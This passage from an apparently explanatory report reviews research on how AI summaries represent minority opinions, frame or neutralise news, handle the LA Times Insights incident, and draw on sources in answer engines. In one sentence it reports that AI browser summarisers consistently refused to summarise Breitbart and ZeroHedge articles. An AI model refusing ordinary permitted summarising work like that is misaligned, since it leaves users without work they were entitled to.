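That advantage mostly disappeared on new subjects. When the team asked about phones in schools and flexible working, DeliberationJudge's correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. The original test was easier than it looked because six people rated each summary, and a random split put nearly every summary in both the training and the test data. Some of the mismatch may also come from disagreement between raters, which would probably limit how well any automatic judge could do. Only one person scored each pairing of an opinion with a summary, so nobody knows how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed.

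DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models, comparing each summary with every comment behind it. The average scores were close, ranging from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a human rating of 3 ("neutral") and 0.625 to a 4 ("slightly good"), so the best and worst models were about half a point apart on the human raters' scale. Scores rose as the models received more comments, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

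To find out how well the summaries represented minority opinions, the team collected 1,000 new comments on tariffs and 1,000 on AI, and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. They also used software to find comments with unusual content, and did this for all ten questions. The table shows how much lower the minority comments scored for representativeness than the rest.

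| Which comments counted as a minority | Question | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Writer believed most people disagreed | Tariffs | up to 0.08 |
| Writer believed most people disagreed | AI in daily life | about 0.02 |
| Content was unusual | Tariffs | about 0.03 |
| Content was unusual | AI in daily life | about 0.04 |
| Content was unusual | All ten | 0.036 |
| Random selection, for comparison | All ten | 0.001 |

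The gap appeared for every model and was over 30 times as large as the one for randomly chosen comments. It was modest in absolute terms, since 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point on the raters' five-point scale and 0.08 is about 0.6. The figures also depend on DeliberationJudge, which may give low scores to unusual comments whatever the summary contains. Comparing random groups can't rule that out, because random groups aren't unusual. Confirming the size of the gap would require a further check with human raters.

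The two kinds of minority, people who felt outnumbered and people whose comments were unusual, overlapped by less than 10%. One person who felt outnumbered had written that it was too early to know what tariffs would do, as many others had. One unusual comment came from someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary is probably better without it. Another said tariffs could restart a public conversation about race, which a policymaker might have wanted to hear. The software treats both comments as minority opinions, and neither method identifies a social group that a summary could erase.

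An earlier abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also reported that comment order affected the summaries. The revised version tested this with two models and found no consistent effect.

Models can also record which side people are on but lose their reasons. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sort 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. All four correctly identified support or opposition in 93% to 96% of the comments that the researchers had checked by hand. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini each divided the arguments into about 235 themes, compared with 162 for Llama 3.3 and 137 for Mistral Medium. Some of the difference is in wording, since two models may label the same theme differently. Still, an official who reads the shorter list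 will see fewer distinct arguments, and the usual accuracy check, which covers only support or opposition, would not reveal this. After seeing the models' labels, a human reader revised their own labels for 40 of the comments, and the new labels often described the argument in a way that none of the models had.

### How much space a small group should get

In the first section, 3 of 200 comments on the barrier came from families in the caravan park below it. Neither proportional nor equal representation seems right here. In a ten-statement summary, the families' proportional share is 0.15 of a statement, which in practice means none. Equal representation would give them five statements and the other 197 people five.

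Researchers who study voting use a rule called justified representation to decide how large a like-minded group must be before a summary has to represent it. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, apply it to platforms where people vote on each other's statements. If n people share a summary with k statements, then in any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement, at least one person must approve of something in the summary. With 100 people and ten statements, the threshold is ten people.

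This rule protects fewer people than it may seem to. If all 30 farmers agree, the single statement they got in the first example satisfies it, although their proportional share is three. If they form three camps of ten with nothing in common, each camp has a claim to a statement. Hafid and colleagues point out that a couple of very popular statements could satisfy the rule and leave the rest of the summary unconstrained, so they also test a stricter version in which each statement has to represent about the same number of people. Neither version helps the caravan park, because in a consultation of 200 people a group needs at least 20 members to qualify.

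The best argument for giving the families more than their share is that comments are not votes. The 200 people are not a representative sample, and an organised campaign can produce many near-identical letters. A council reads comments partly to learn things it doesn't know, and it can learn them from one person. In the Claritin tweets, women mentioned heart palpitations and shortness of breath as side effects and men did not. A doctor would want to know about the palpitations even if very few people had reported them. The families in the caravan park also have more to lose from a flood than anyone else who wrote in.

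Rarity alone is still not a reason to give a view extra space. Suppose two of the 200 comments demand that the council clear the caravan park and send its residents elsewhere. These comments are also a small minority, and giving them more space would make the hostility look more common than it is, though the council may still need to know it exists. A model that decides which small views matter is making a political judgement, and people whose views get less space as a result could reasonably complain that no one can check that judgement by counting comments.

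A summary can avoid much of the conflict by treating whether it mentions a view separately from how common it makes the view look. "Most residents want the barrier repaired. Three families living below it asked for a flood warning system" gives the families a full sentence without exaggerating their numbers. An auditor would then have to check both. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that which of the two is checked can change which system looks better. Five language models compared answers based on different selections of customer reviews. A method that matched the proportions of views beat one that maximised variety by 8 percentage points when the models judged whether an answer reflected how common each view was, but the two methods were about level when the models judged only whether the answer mentioned every view. Given how poorly model judges matched people in DeliberationBank,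 the 8 points are a rough guide at best.

### Identity and opinion

Counting by group also assumes that a group's members think alike. Suppose that 27 of the 30 farmers complain about water on their fields and three are pleased with the barrier. A summary with three statements from farmers could meet the proportional target by quoting only the three who are pleased, and so omit the main complaint. The same problem arises in the #MeToo tweets, where one man wrote that pain knows no gender and another used the hashtag "FeminismIsCancer". A count by gender treats both tweets as equally representative of men.

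Survey data suggest that this problem is common. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) compared the answers of Americans who matched on traits such as age, sex, race, education and income. Their agreement was only moderate, at around 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. On most topics, about 80% of pairs of people who gave the same answer to at least 70% of the questions they had in common had different political ideologies. This high figure is partly to be expected, because most randomly chosen pairs will also differ when people can choose among several ideological labels.

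Some researchers therefore group the comments by content. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes a recent move from counting demographic groups to checking which opinions a summary covers. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) shows how this can work. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar statements about a city were to one another, and assumed that people who wrote similar statements would approve of each other's. They then calculated how well a ten-statement summary served each writer. They found that it served people who wanted better traffic flow poorly, a group no one had specified in advance.

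Most of the evidence on fair summaries concerns opinions rather than identities. Of the six collections that Zhang and colleagues used, only the Claritin tweets are grouped by a demographic trait. The others are grouped by political side, star rating, sentiment or speaker, and all five collections in Li and colleagues' study are grouped by opinion or political leaning. These studies show that models often distort the balance of views, but they provide much less evidence on whether summaries of public debate leave out women, migrants or disabled people.

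Grouping by opinion can't settle that, because a summary may keep an opinion but leave out who holds it. Suppose two residents of the town mention in passing that water from the barrier runs onto farmland, and the summary reads "Some residents worry about flooded fields". The summary would pass a check of opinions because it includes the complaint, but the council would not learn that 27 of the people who work those fields had written to say so.

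## Do AI summaries tilt the news, or make it more neutral?

A summary can keep every opinion, say who holds it and still push readers towards one side. Here are two reports of Amina Yusuf's warning about the flood barrier:

> The barrier will fail within five years unless the council pays for repairs, its designer said.

> The barrier will last more than five years if the council pays for repairs, its designer said.

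Most readers will take the two sentences to mean the same thing, and a fact-checker would have little reason to accept one and reject the other. But "will fail unless" sounds like a warning to a negligent council, while "will last if" sounds like good news with a condition. The sentences differ in framing, which is the selection and emphasis that lead a reader towards one interpretation of the same facts. Some researchers have found that language models add framing to the news, and others that models remove it. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams compared the summaries with different things.

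### More framing than in human summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, took a standard collection of BBC News articles, each with a one-sentence human summary, and compared those summaries with ones written by 27 models. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the story through a recognisable interpretation, for instance by assigning blame, using judgemental words or stressing one side. One human summary, counted as unframed, said that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary, counted as framed, said instead that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. The two summaries differ in more than framing, because the model also left out the species, the detail that made the story news.

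Three OpenAI models labelled 15,499 model-written summaries by majority vote. An expert in framing analysis also labelled 320 of them, consulting a second expert when unsure. Agreement between the experts and the models was 0.61 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Where the models saw framing, the experts agreed 77.8% of the time, and where the models saw none, the experts still found it in 16.3% of cases. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the models' counts:

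framing rate = 0.778f + 0.163(1 − f)

Here f is the share of summaries that the models labelled as framed. The human summaries of political news had a corrected rate of about 53%, so the models had labelled about 60% of them as framed. The experts checked only summaries written by models, so the correction may not be accurate for human ones.

Nearly all the more capable models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, framed political news more often than people did. Many of them also exceeded the human rate of 31% for health and science. Older and smaller models often had lower rates than people, but Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that these models' summaries were sometimes too poor to convey any interpretation. Models with extra training on the BBC collection had rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their ordinary versions. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore be due to the BBC's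 restrained house style.

The benchmark can't show that a model introduced the framing, because it compares summaries with other summaries and not with the articles. If the BBC's own article called the meat sales a scandal, the model's summary was faithful and the human one changed the tone. Length may also matter, since a longer text has more room for a judgemental phrase. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, although the correlation was weak (0.19). The label also doesn't record which way a summary leans, so a high rate could come from summaries that lean in opposite directions. All 27 models date from 2024 or earlier.

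### Changes between source and summary

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then classified every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a change of framing when a summary's label differed from its source's.

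| Summaries with a changed label | Product reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

This definition is much narrower than the one in *Frame In, Frame Out*. "Police officers shot and killed him" and "He died in an officer-involved shooting" are both negative, so replacing one with the other would not count as a change.

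The figures also include mistakes by the classifier. In a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and its summary were independent, the classifier would give the two texts different labels about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08) even when their tone was the same. That is roughly the rate in the table for three of the four models. The errors are probably related, since a review that is hard to classify tends to have a summary that is too, so the true noise should be smaller. Still, the results for reviews don't establish that those three models changed the tone of one review in seven. Phi-3-mini's 34.5% is too high for classifier error alone to explain.

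A changed label doesn't always mean a worse summary. One customer called a Samsung tablet fun and useful, complained at length about its storage and battery, and ended by saying they were returning it. The classifier labelled this review neutral. GPT-3.5's summary mentioned the good points more briefly, then the faults and the return, and the classifier labelled it negative. Many shoppers would consider that summary fair, since the customer was returning the tablet.

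In the news interviews, the most common change for every model was from negative to neutral, in 9% to 13% of summaries. Another 7% to 9% went from neutral to negative, and almost none went from positive to negative or the reverse. So although researchers can cite this study as evidence that models distort the news, its models toned down the news more often than they inflamed it. They were also small or old even when the study came out. The three open models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 is several generations behind current models.

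### Left, right and centre

Tone is a poor guide to political slant, since an article can be cheerful and partisan. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (2025) examined political slant using 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights in the United States. Summaries by several well-known models consistently leaned towards the Democrats.

In January 2026, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues reported a pull towards the centre instead, in *Left, Right, or Center?*. They gave nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, two tasks. In one, the models labelled each of 12,000 political articles as left, centre or right. The correct labels came from AllSides, which rates the political leaning of American news. Each label applied to a third of the articles, so guessing would score 33%. Claude scored highest, at 48%, and the commercial models tended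 to call slanted articles centrist.

In the writing task, the models were told to write four summaries of each of 1,000 other articles: one faithful, one centrist, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then classified the political leaning of each summary. When told to write a right-leaning summary, Grok 4 produced one 83% of the time, Claude and GPT-5 about 61%, and the four small open models at most 17%. Every model succeeded more often when told to lean left, and most of the failed attempts were centrist. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models less likely to use partisan language, but they didn't test this.

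These results describe what models do when someone asks for a slant, which few news readers do. The faithful summaries are closer to ordinary use, and only 38% to 44% of them got the same label as the original article. Much of this mismatch could come from the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, which matched the AllSides label for only about 47% of the full articles in the labelling task. Even summaries that perfectly preserved the articles' slant would therefore score about 47%. Grok 4's faithful summaries scored 44%, so they may have lost very little of it.

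### The browser audit

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, July 2026) audited the summary features of three browsers in everyday use, Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, which is built around AI. In February and March 2026, all three browsers summarised the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each on the left, centre and right. Language models and other classifiers then scored the articles and the 41,331 summaries on the same scales. The table shows the share of texts with each property.

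| | Articles | Edge | Comet | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean left | 21% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Lean right | 18% | 9% | 18% | 15% |
| Negative about Republicans | 31% | 24% | 26% | 25% |
| Positive about Republicans | 6% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Negative in tone | 49% | 35% | 38% | 35% |
| Express anger | 60% | 20% | 41% | 33% |
| Express fear | 78% | 65% | 72% | 72% |

In every browser, the summaries were less angry, fearful and negative than the articles. Political slant changed less, and the amount depended on the browser. Edge removed much of the slant, while Comet left the overall slant almost unchanged.

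Xia and colleagues emphasise that, on average, 31% of slanted articles got a less slanted summary, while only 5% of neutral articles got a slanted one. This contrast probably exaggerates the effect. In a check on 100 texts, the political slant model's labels matched a human reader's 80% of the time. If the model wrongly labelled an article as slanted, it would probably label the summary neutral even if the slant hadn't changed. The overall shares in the table are more reliable, because the same kinds of error should affect articles and summaries alike. However, summaries may give the classifier fewer signs of anger or slant to detect simply because they are shorter.

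The source article fully supported 83% of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5%. The rest contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. When a researcher checked 90 summaries by hand, only 9 of their 880 sentences contained a wholly invented claim, though each of the 9 was in a different summary. Misattribution was the most common error, with 51 cases. It often happened when a browser merged what two people had said. In one article, a rights advocate expected about 200 immigration agents to begin raids in Chicago before dawn, while local officials expected only that there would be raids in several cities. The summary attributed the advocate's details to the officials as well. Xia and colleagues consider most of the errors minor, which is true for the outline of a story, but misattribution matters more to the people who are credited with someone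 else's claims.

The browsers treated the two parties slightly differently. Among articles favourable to Republicans, 41% got a more neutral summary, compared with 23% of those critical of Republicans. For Democrats the rates were nearly equal, at 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues read a sample of 20 articles and concluded that the way the articles were written explains at least part of the difference. Praise often consists of a flattering tone or a choice of quotations, which a summary easily loses, whereas criticism more often consists of specific claims, which a summary keeps. Despite this difference, the overall balance changed little in two of the browsers. The original articles were negative about Republicans five times as often as they were positive, and this ratio stayed almost the same in Comet and Chrome but rose to seven in Edge.

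Edge shows the best evidence of a real tilt. It made 53% of right-leaning articles more neutral but only 34% of left-leaning ones, while the other two browsers treated both sides about equally. Edge usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. It could also hide a writer's position. Comet's summary said one article "argues that blaming Trump" for something was misleading, while Edge's said the article discussed whether Trump was responsible. This may be a sensible way to handle slant in a news report, but it omits the writer's opinion when the source is an opinion column.

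The audit also leaves out some of the most partisan journalism. Xia and colleagues planned to include the right-wing site Breitbart and the financial blog ZeroHedge but dropped both because the browsers consistently refused to summarise them.

### How the findings fit together

Evidence that models frame stories more often than people who write BBC summaries is compatible with evidence that models write more neutrally than the American press, which includes columns and partisan outlets. For example, a newspaper column might call the council's treatment of a flood barrier "criminal negligence". A model summarises it as "The council has neglected the barrier", and an editor as "A columnist discusses the state of the barrier." Xia and colleagues would record a reduction in negativity, because the model's sentence is milder than the column. Pastorino and Moosavi would record more framing than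 in a human summary, because the model's sentence is more critical than the editor's.

The studies also differ on whether a more neutral tone is a fault. Alessa and colleagues count turning a negative interview into a neutral summary as unwanted interference with the source, while Xia and colleagues count the same kind of change as a desirable reduction in negative emotion. Alessa and colleagues are right if the only standard is faithfulness to the source, because a browser that makes an angry article sound calmer has misreported it. Someone who wants less hostility in politics may still prefer the calmer version.

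The studies also tested different models. *Frame In, Frame Out* and the study by Alessa and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, mostly outside any product, while the browsers used 2026 systems with instructions that only their makers know. Nobody has applied all these measures to the same models and articles, so it isn't clear whether newer models are more neutral or the studies measured different things.

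### When anger is part of the story

A calmer summary can lose a complaint that deserved a hearing. Suppose one of the farmers below the barrier writes to the council:

> You have flooded our fields three winters running to keep the town dry, and you have never paid us a penny.

A summary might read "Farmers expressed frustration about the barrier's impact on farmland." This omits the three winters of flooding, the lack of compensation and the council's responsibility for both. It reports only the farmers' frustration, which the council can answer with sympathy. Another summary might read "Farmers say the council has let their fields flood for three winters and paid no compensation." This is also calmer than the letter, but the council would have to dispute the facts or pay. So a summary can remove the anger without removing the grievance, provided it keeps what happened, how often and who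 was responsible.

The browser audit measured anger but not whether the browsers kept complaints. Its findings on criticism of Republicans are mildly reassuring, because the browsers mostly kept criticism that rested on specific claims. But those were journalists' criticisms of a political party. Complaints from people who describe mistreatment without a reporter's vocabulary may be more likely to disappear, as happened to the woman whose account of abuse was dropped from her life story.

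One of the audit's quality measures adds to this concern. Xia and colleagues scored how "personal" each text was and treated a less personal summary as an improvement. Their scale counts anecdotes and stories of individuals as personal, along with the writer's opinions. About 73% of the articles with a personal tone got a less personal summary. If a report on the flood barrier opened with a family in the caravan park who had lost their home, a summary that left the family out would score better. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that tone and emphasis can convey how important or urgent an event is, and that summaries that weaken them reflect less of what the journalist intended.

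Anger can also be unjustified. Summarising that tones down a report about the mistreatment of refugees will also tone down an article that incites readers against refugees, and in the second case the calmer version does less harm. Neutral wording may also make people more willing to listen to their opponents. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, found that conservatives trusted liberal headlines more after a substantial reframing, although a lighter edit had no effect. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by choosing how much emotion a summary should contain. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, developed a method for deliberately preserving an article's moral judgement, which did so better than ordinary summarising while maintaining the overall quality of the summaries.

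### The Los Angeles Times and the Klan

Another way to pursue neutrality is to leave an article unchanged and add opposing views. The *Los Angeles Times* tried this on 3 March 2025 with a tool called Insights. For some columns and other opinion pieces, the tool estimated the writer's political position, summarised the piece and listed different views on its subject. In *A letter to readers*, the newspaper's owner, Soon-Shiong (2025), presented the tool as a way to see "a wide range of different AI-enabled perspectives". The newspaper's editors did not check the results before publication.

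One of the pieces was a column by Gustavo Arellano about Anaheim, a city near Los Angeles. A hundred years earlier, its residents had removed four members of the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist organisation, from the city council. Arellano called the Klan's presence a stain on Anaheim's history and argued that the city's leaders should remember how residents had fought back. Insights added two notes under the heading "different views on the topic", both reproduced in TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*. One said that local histories occasionally presented the Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". The other said that critics thought focusing on the Klan distracted from Anaheim's identity today as a diverse city, and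 that some residents saw recent Klan rallies as isolated incidents.

The newspaper removed the notes the next day, but a *New York Times* reporter had already posted them online, and other outlets soon covered the story. The Daily Beast made the harshest charge in its headline, *MAGA Newspaper Owner's AI Bot Defends KKK*. Reilly's CNN report, *The LA Times' new AI tool sympathized with the KKK*, referred to "pro-KKK arguments".

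Arellano disagreed. "AI actually got that right," he wrote in a post quoted by AsAmNews (2025). He had covered the subject for 25 years, and in his experience people in the county had played down the Klan's racism since the 1920s. In a later article he italicized the note's last four words, "minimizing its ideological threat," because much of the coverage had left them out. With those words restored, the sentence can be read as a criticism of the local histories. The newspaper's managing editor, Hector Becerra, also denied that the note had defended the Klan, according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. He said the note's passive and "almost, like, backwards" wording made it seem too soft.

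Arellano and Becerra have a good case about the sentence, but the heading weakens it. A note criticising histories that played down the Klan would agree with the column, so it would not belong under "different views". A reader who trusted the heading would naturally take those histories as an alternative to Arellano's account. The same words in a box called "historical background" would probably have caused no scandal.

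The heading also created false balance, which means presenting two positions as if they had comparable support or merit when they do not, and which can happen without a false statement. Futurism conceded that the claims in the notes weren't exactly wrong, but objected that they gave publicity, "with no rebuttal", to arguments that soften the Klan's image. Readers who see a column followed by opposing views will reasonably assume that informed people disagree about the subject. If a tool adds opposing views in the same format to a column on property tax and a column on whether the Klan was a hate movement, readers have no way to tell that informed people disagree only about the first.

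The note about critics received less attention, although it is the clearer example. It is a real counterargument to the column, but it leaves out who the critics are, how many there are and how Arellano would reply. An editor who wanted to include it would have had to find a critic to name, and might have discovered there were very few.

Removing every objectionable view would also deprive readers of useful context. Local histories had played down the Klan, which helps explain why Arellano thought the anniversary needed attention. A better note might have read: "Some local histories have played down the Klan's racism, as Arellano himself has pointed out." This keeps the information but presents it as part of the history instead of as a rival opinion.

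The newspaper took Insights off that one column and kept it on others. Euronews (2025) reports that, on another subject, the tool wrote that conservative advocates, including groups behind the policy programme Project 2025, believed that policies to make LGBTQ+ people more visible promoted "toxic normalization". This note is better in one respect, because it attributes the opinion, which has real political support, so readers wouldn't be misled about whether the dispute exists. But the phrase describes the ordinary presence of LGBTQ+ people as poisonous, and accurate attribution doesn't make it less demeaning to them. Leaving it out would hide how these groups argue, so it is fairer to quote it with a response from LGBTQ+ people.

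## What happens when the system also chooses the sources?

A council officer who has a model summarise 200 comments on the flood barrier can go back and read them. Someone who asks an answer engine whether the barrier is fair to farmers supplies only the question, and the system picks the pages. If five of the six pages come from the town, a faithful summary will mostly give the town's view, and checking it against those pages will reveal no errors.

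### Two modest losses

Suppose that 100 web pages about the barrier support the council and 100 support the farmers. Over a month, people ask an answer engine many questions about the barrier. The engine retrieves 50 of the pages that support the council and 40 of those that support the farmers. It then uses something from half of those 50 pages but only two fifths of those 40.

| | Council's pages | Farmers' pages | Farmers' rate compared with the council's |
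|---|---|---|---|
| On the web | 100 | 100 | |
| Retrieved | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Used in an answer | 25 | 16 | 64% |

Either step alone would just pass the 80% rule that American regulators apply to hiring, but together they fail it because the rates multiply (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). The two steps can also offset each other. If the model were a quarter more likely to use a farmers' page once it had retrieved one, the final numbers would be equal (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). A skewed search therefore makes a skewed answer likely but not certain, so an auditor has to measure both steps.

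Retrieval can be skewed even when the collection is balanced. *Beyond Relevance* (2024) tested retrievers, the programs that pick documents for a question, on collections with equal numbers of documents from each side. Even with neutrally worded questions, the retrievers favoured documents that supported a claim over those that opposed it, and right-wing news over other news. Reading only a few pages also limits what an answer can include. In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024), five documents did not cover the range of views on a question. The best set-up found every perspective within its first 100 documents for 83% of questions, needing about 18 on average for those questions. Both studies tested retrievers on their own, and an answer engine that runs several searches may do better.

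### The same queries on five systems

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined both steps in working systems. They took 11,000 real Google queries from a collection compiled around 2018, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, such as religion, sport and politics. They sent these to ordinary Google Search, Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity's search service with the model Grok 4.1 Fast, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, which they ran with and without web search. Google produced an overview for 58% of the queries.

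The systems relied on different kinds of site:

| Share of cited or listed sites | Google Search | AI Overviews | GPT-4o-mini with search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedias and reference | 11.0% | 10.3% | 27.3% | 13.1% |
| News | 1.7% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 0.4% |
| Government and institutions | 7.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The researchers measured how much of each cited page reached the answer, using 100 queries per topic for each system. They adapted the coverage measures that Li and colleagues had designed for fixed sets of texts. They split the cited pages into passages of about 100 words. For each statement, a page's score was that of the passage that best supported it. A page's coverage was its average score across the statements, which they compared with the average for all pages cited in the same answer.

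In AI Overviews, coverage of pages from social media and forums was 22 percentage points below that of the average page in the same answer. Average coverage was about 45%, so the overviews reflected these pages roughly half as much as others. The overviews also cited such sites less often than Google Search listed them (8.5% against 13.4%, a ratio of 0.63). Multiplying the two ratios gives about 0.3, so this material had perhaps a third of the presence in the overviews that its place in ordinary search results would suggest. This estimate is rough, partly because Google produced overviews for some topics much more often than for others.

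Huang and colleagues conclude that writing the answer compounds the bias in source selection. Their data support this in two cases. AI Overviews cited forums, and GPT-4o-mini cited encyclopaedias, far more often than Google listed them, and both systems then covered those sources slightly more than others. But AI Overviews cited encyclopaedias about as often as Google Search listed them, so any advantage encyclopaedias had there arose only in the writing. Government pages were also disadvantaged only in the writing.

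Coverage was also lower for pages with a negative tone, by 14 points in AI Overviews and 10 in Perplexity's answers. The difference was not significant for GPT-4o-mini. A farmer's angry page about flooded fields could therefore appear among the links but contribute little to the text.

The coverage figures favour long pages, because they use each page's best passage and a long page has more chances to match. If each passage had a 5% chance of seeming to support a statement by accident, a page with 20 passages would have a 64% chance. When the researchers averaged over a page's passages instead, the disadvantage of short pages in a sample of AI Overviews fell from 22 points to 1. They report this check for page length but not for types of site, so part of the forum gap may come from the method if the forum pages were shorter than the encyclopaedia articles. Low coverage can also be reasonable,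 since a forum page may only repeat what better pages explain.

Huang and colleagues also examined hedging. Tentative words such as "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's text without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% of the text in AI Overviews. The researchers worry that search makes answers sound more certain than their sources. However, they compared the answers with those of a model that had no sources, where there is good reason to hedge. Words of certainty such as "always" also became rarer, though by a smaller proportion. Tentative words were nearly as common in Perplexity's answers as in those of GPT-4o-mini without search.

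All the Google searches came from Urbana, Illinois, and the audit captured each system at a single point in time. The researchers warn that these systems change often and that results vary by region. They did not measure political slant, and many of the queries ask for facts about songs, films or sports results, where there is little debate to misrepresent.

### Whose comments reach the answer on Reddit

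On the open web, nobody can list everything that an answer engine might have used. Reddit's search feature, Reddit Answers, is easier to study because it writes answers from the site's own discussions, so researchers can read the comments it left out as well as those it used.

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, collected a year of posts from 20 communities where people seek advice or support, ten large and ten small. They used a language model to turn posts into 10,000 short questions, 500 per community, and put each question to Reddit Answers three times, about five hours apart. They downloaded the discussions behind the 30,000 answers. These discussions contained 14.68 million comments from 8,590 communities.

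To find out which comments the system was more likely to use, the researchers compared comments within the same discussion, so that differences in subject or popularity between discussions could not affect the result. Reddit's users vote comments up or down, and these votes mattered most. The typical comment that the system used ranked above 91% of the comments in its discussion by score, compared with 45% for the typical comment it passed over. The comments it used also appeared earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Direct replies to the post made up 92% of the comments used but only 53% of all comments. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.5% of those used.

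Style also mattered. A comment one standard deviation more formal than average had 49% higher odds of selection, while one that drew more on personal experience had 21% lower odds. Formal comments might be better answers, so the researchers repeated the analysis with direct replies only. Both effects shrank, to 33% and 13%. Reddit users also gave lower scores to comments about personal experience, and visibility accounted for 37% of these comments' disadvantage, so the system reproduced some of the voters' preference and added to it.

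Whether this is a fault depends on the question. One of the test questions asked how worrying a particular white blood cell count was, and a formal reply with a link to a medical source may well be the best one. Another asked, "How long was your longest health anxiety flare-up?" Only people's own experiences can answer that. Imagine this reply:

> Mine lasted most of last winter. My sister rang every night and that got me through.

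An answer might turn one person's account of a winter flare-up into "Flare-ups can last for months, and support from family can help." The advice is sensible, but readers can no longer tell that it comes from one person's experience.

Goyal and colleagues found this kind of change when they compared answers to 1,000 of the questions with the comments that the answers quoted. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the comments but 0.06% in the answers. Much of that drop would occur in any retelling, since a faithful summary would change "my sister rang" to "her sister rang". But it would keep the past tense, and words about the past also fell, from 2.7% to 0.9%. Words about feelings did not become rarer, so the answers still discussed emotions, but less often as part of something that had happened to someone. Reddit Answers links its quotations to the original comments, so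 readers can follow the links to read the original story.

The choice of sources also explained most of the variation between repeated answers. For questions from the large communities, two runs with identical sources gave nearly identical text 90% of the time. When the sources differed, this happened in one of 8,657 pairs. Repeated runs used identical sources less often for the small communities (25% of pairs) than for the large ones (42%).

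The system also drew about two thirds of its posts from larger communities when answering questions from small ones. Five of the ten small communities serve a particular country, including one for personal finance in New Zealand. One question from that community asked about the best savings accounts for children without naming the country, because the researchers had removed nationality from questions unless it was essential. Some of the drift towards larger communities may therefore come from this editing. But real users also leave out their country, and advice about American banks would not help a parent in Auckland.

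The audit identifies kinds of comment and did not test whether women, migrants or disabled people were disadvantaged. The researchers deliberately removed most details about such characteristics from the questions. They studied one site over a short period and warn against assuming that the patterns hold elsewhere. Other systems may not show the comments that the audited system leaves out. When the team put 1,000 of the questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, only 18 of 4,932 citations were to Reddit. Official sites, such as those of the US tax authority and Britain's National Health Service, were cited much more often.

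### One claim in nine

Google describes AI Overviews as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results". *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested this with 55,393 searches on topics trending in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. The searches produced 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into single claims and checked 98,020 of these claims against the full text of the cited pages.

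The study found no proper support for 11.0% of the claims, about one in nine. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point. For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim, and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another. One overview, for example, said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a page it cited said the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The average overview contained about 13 claims, so one or two would lack support.

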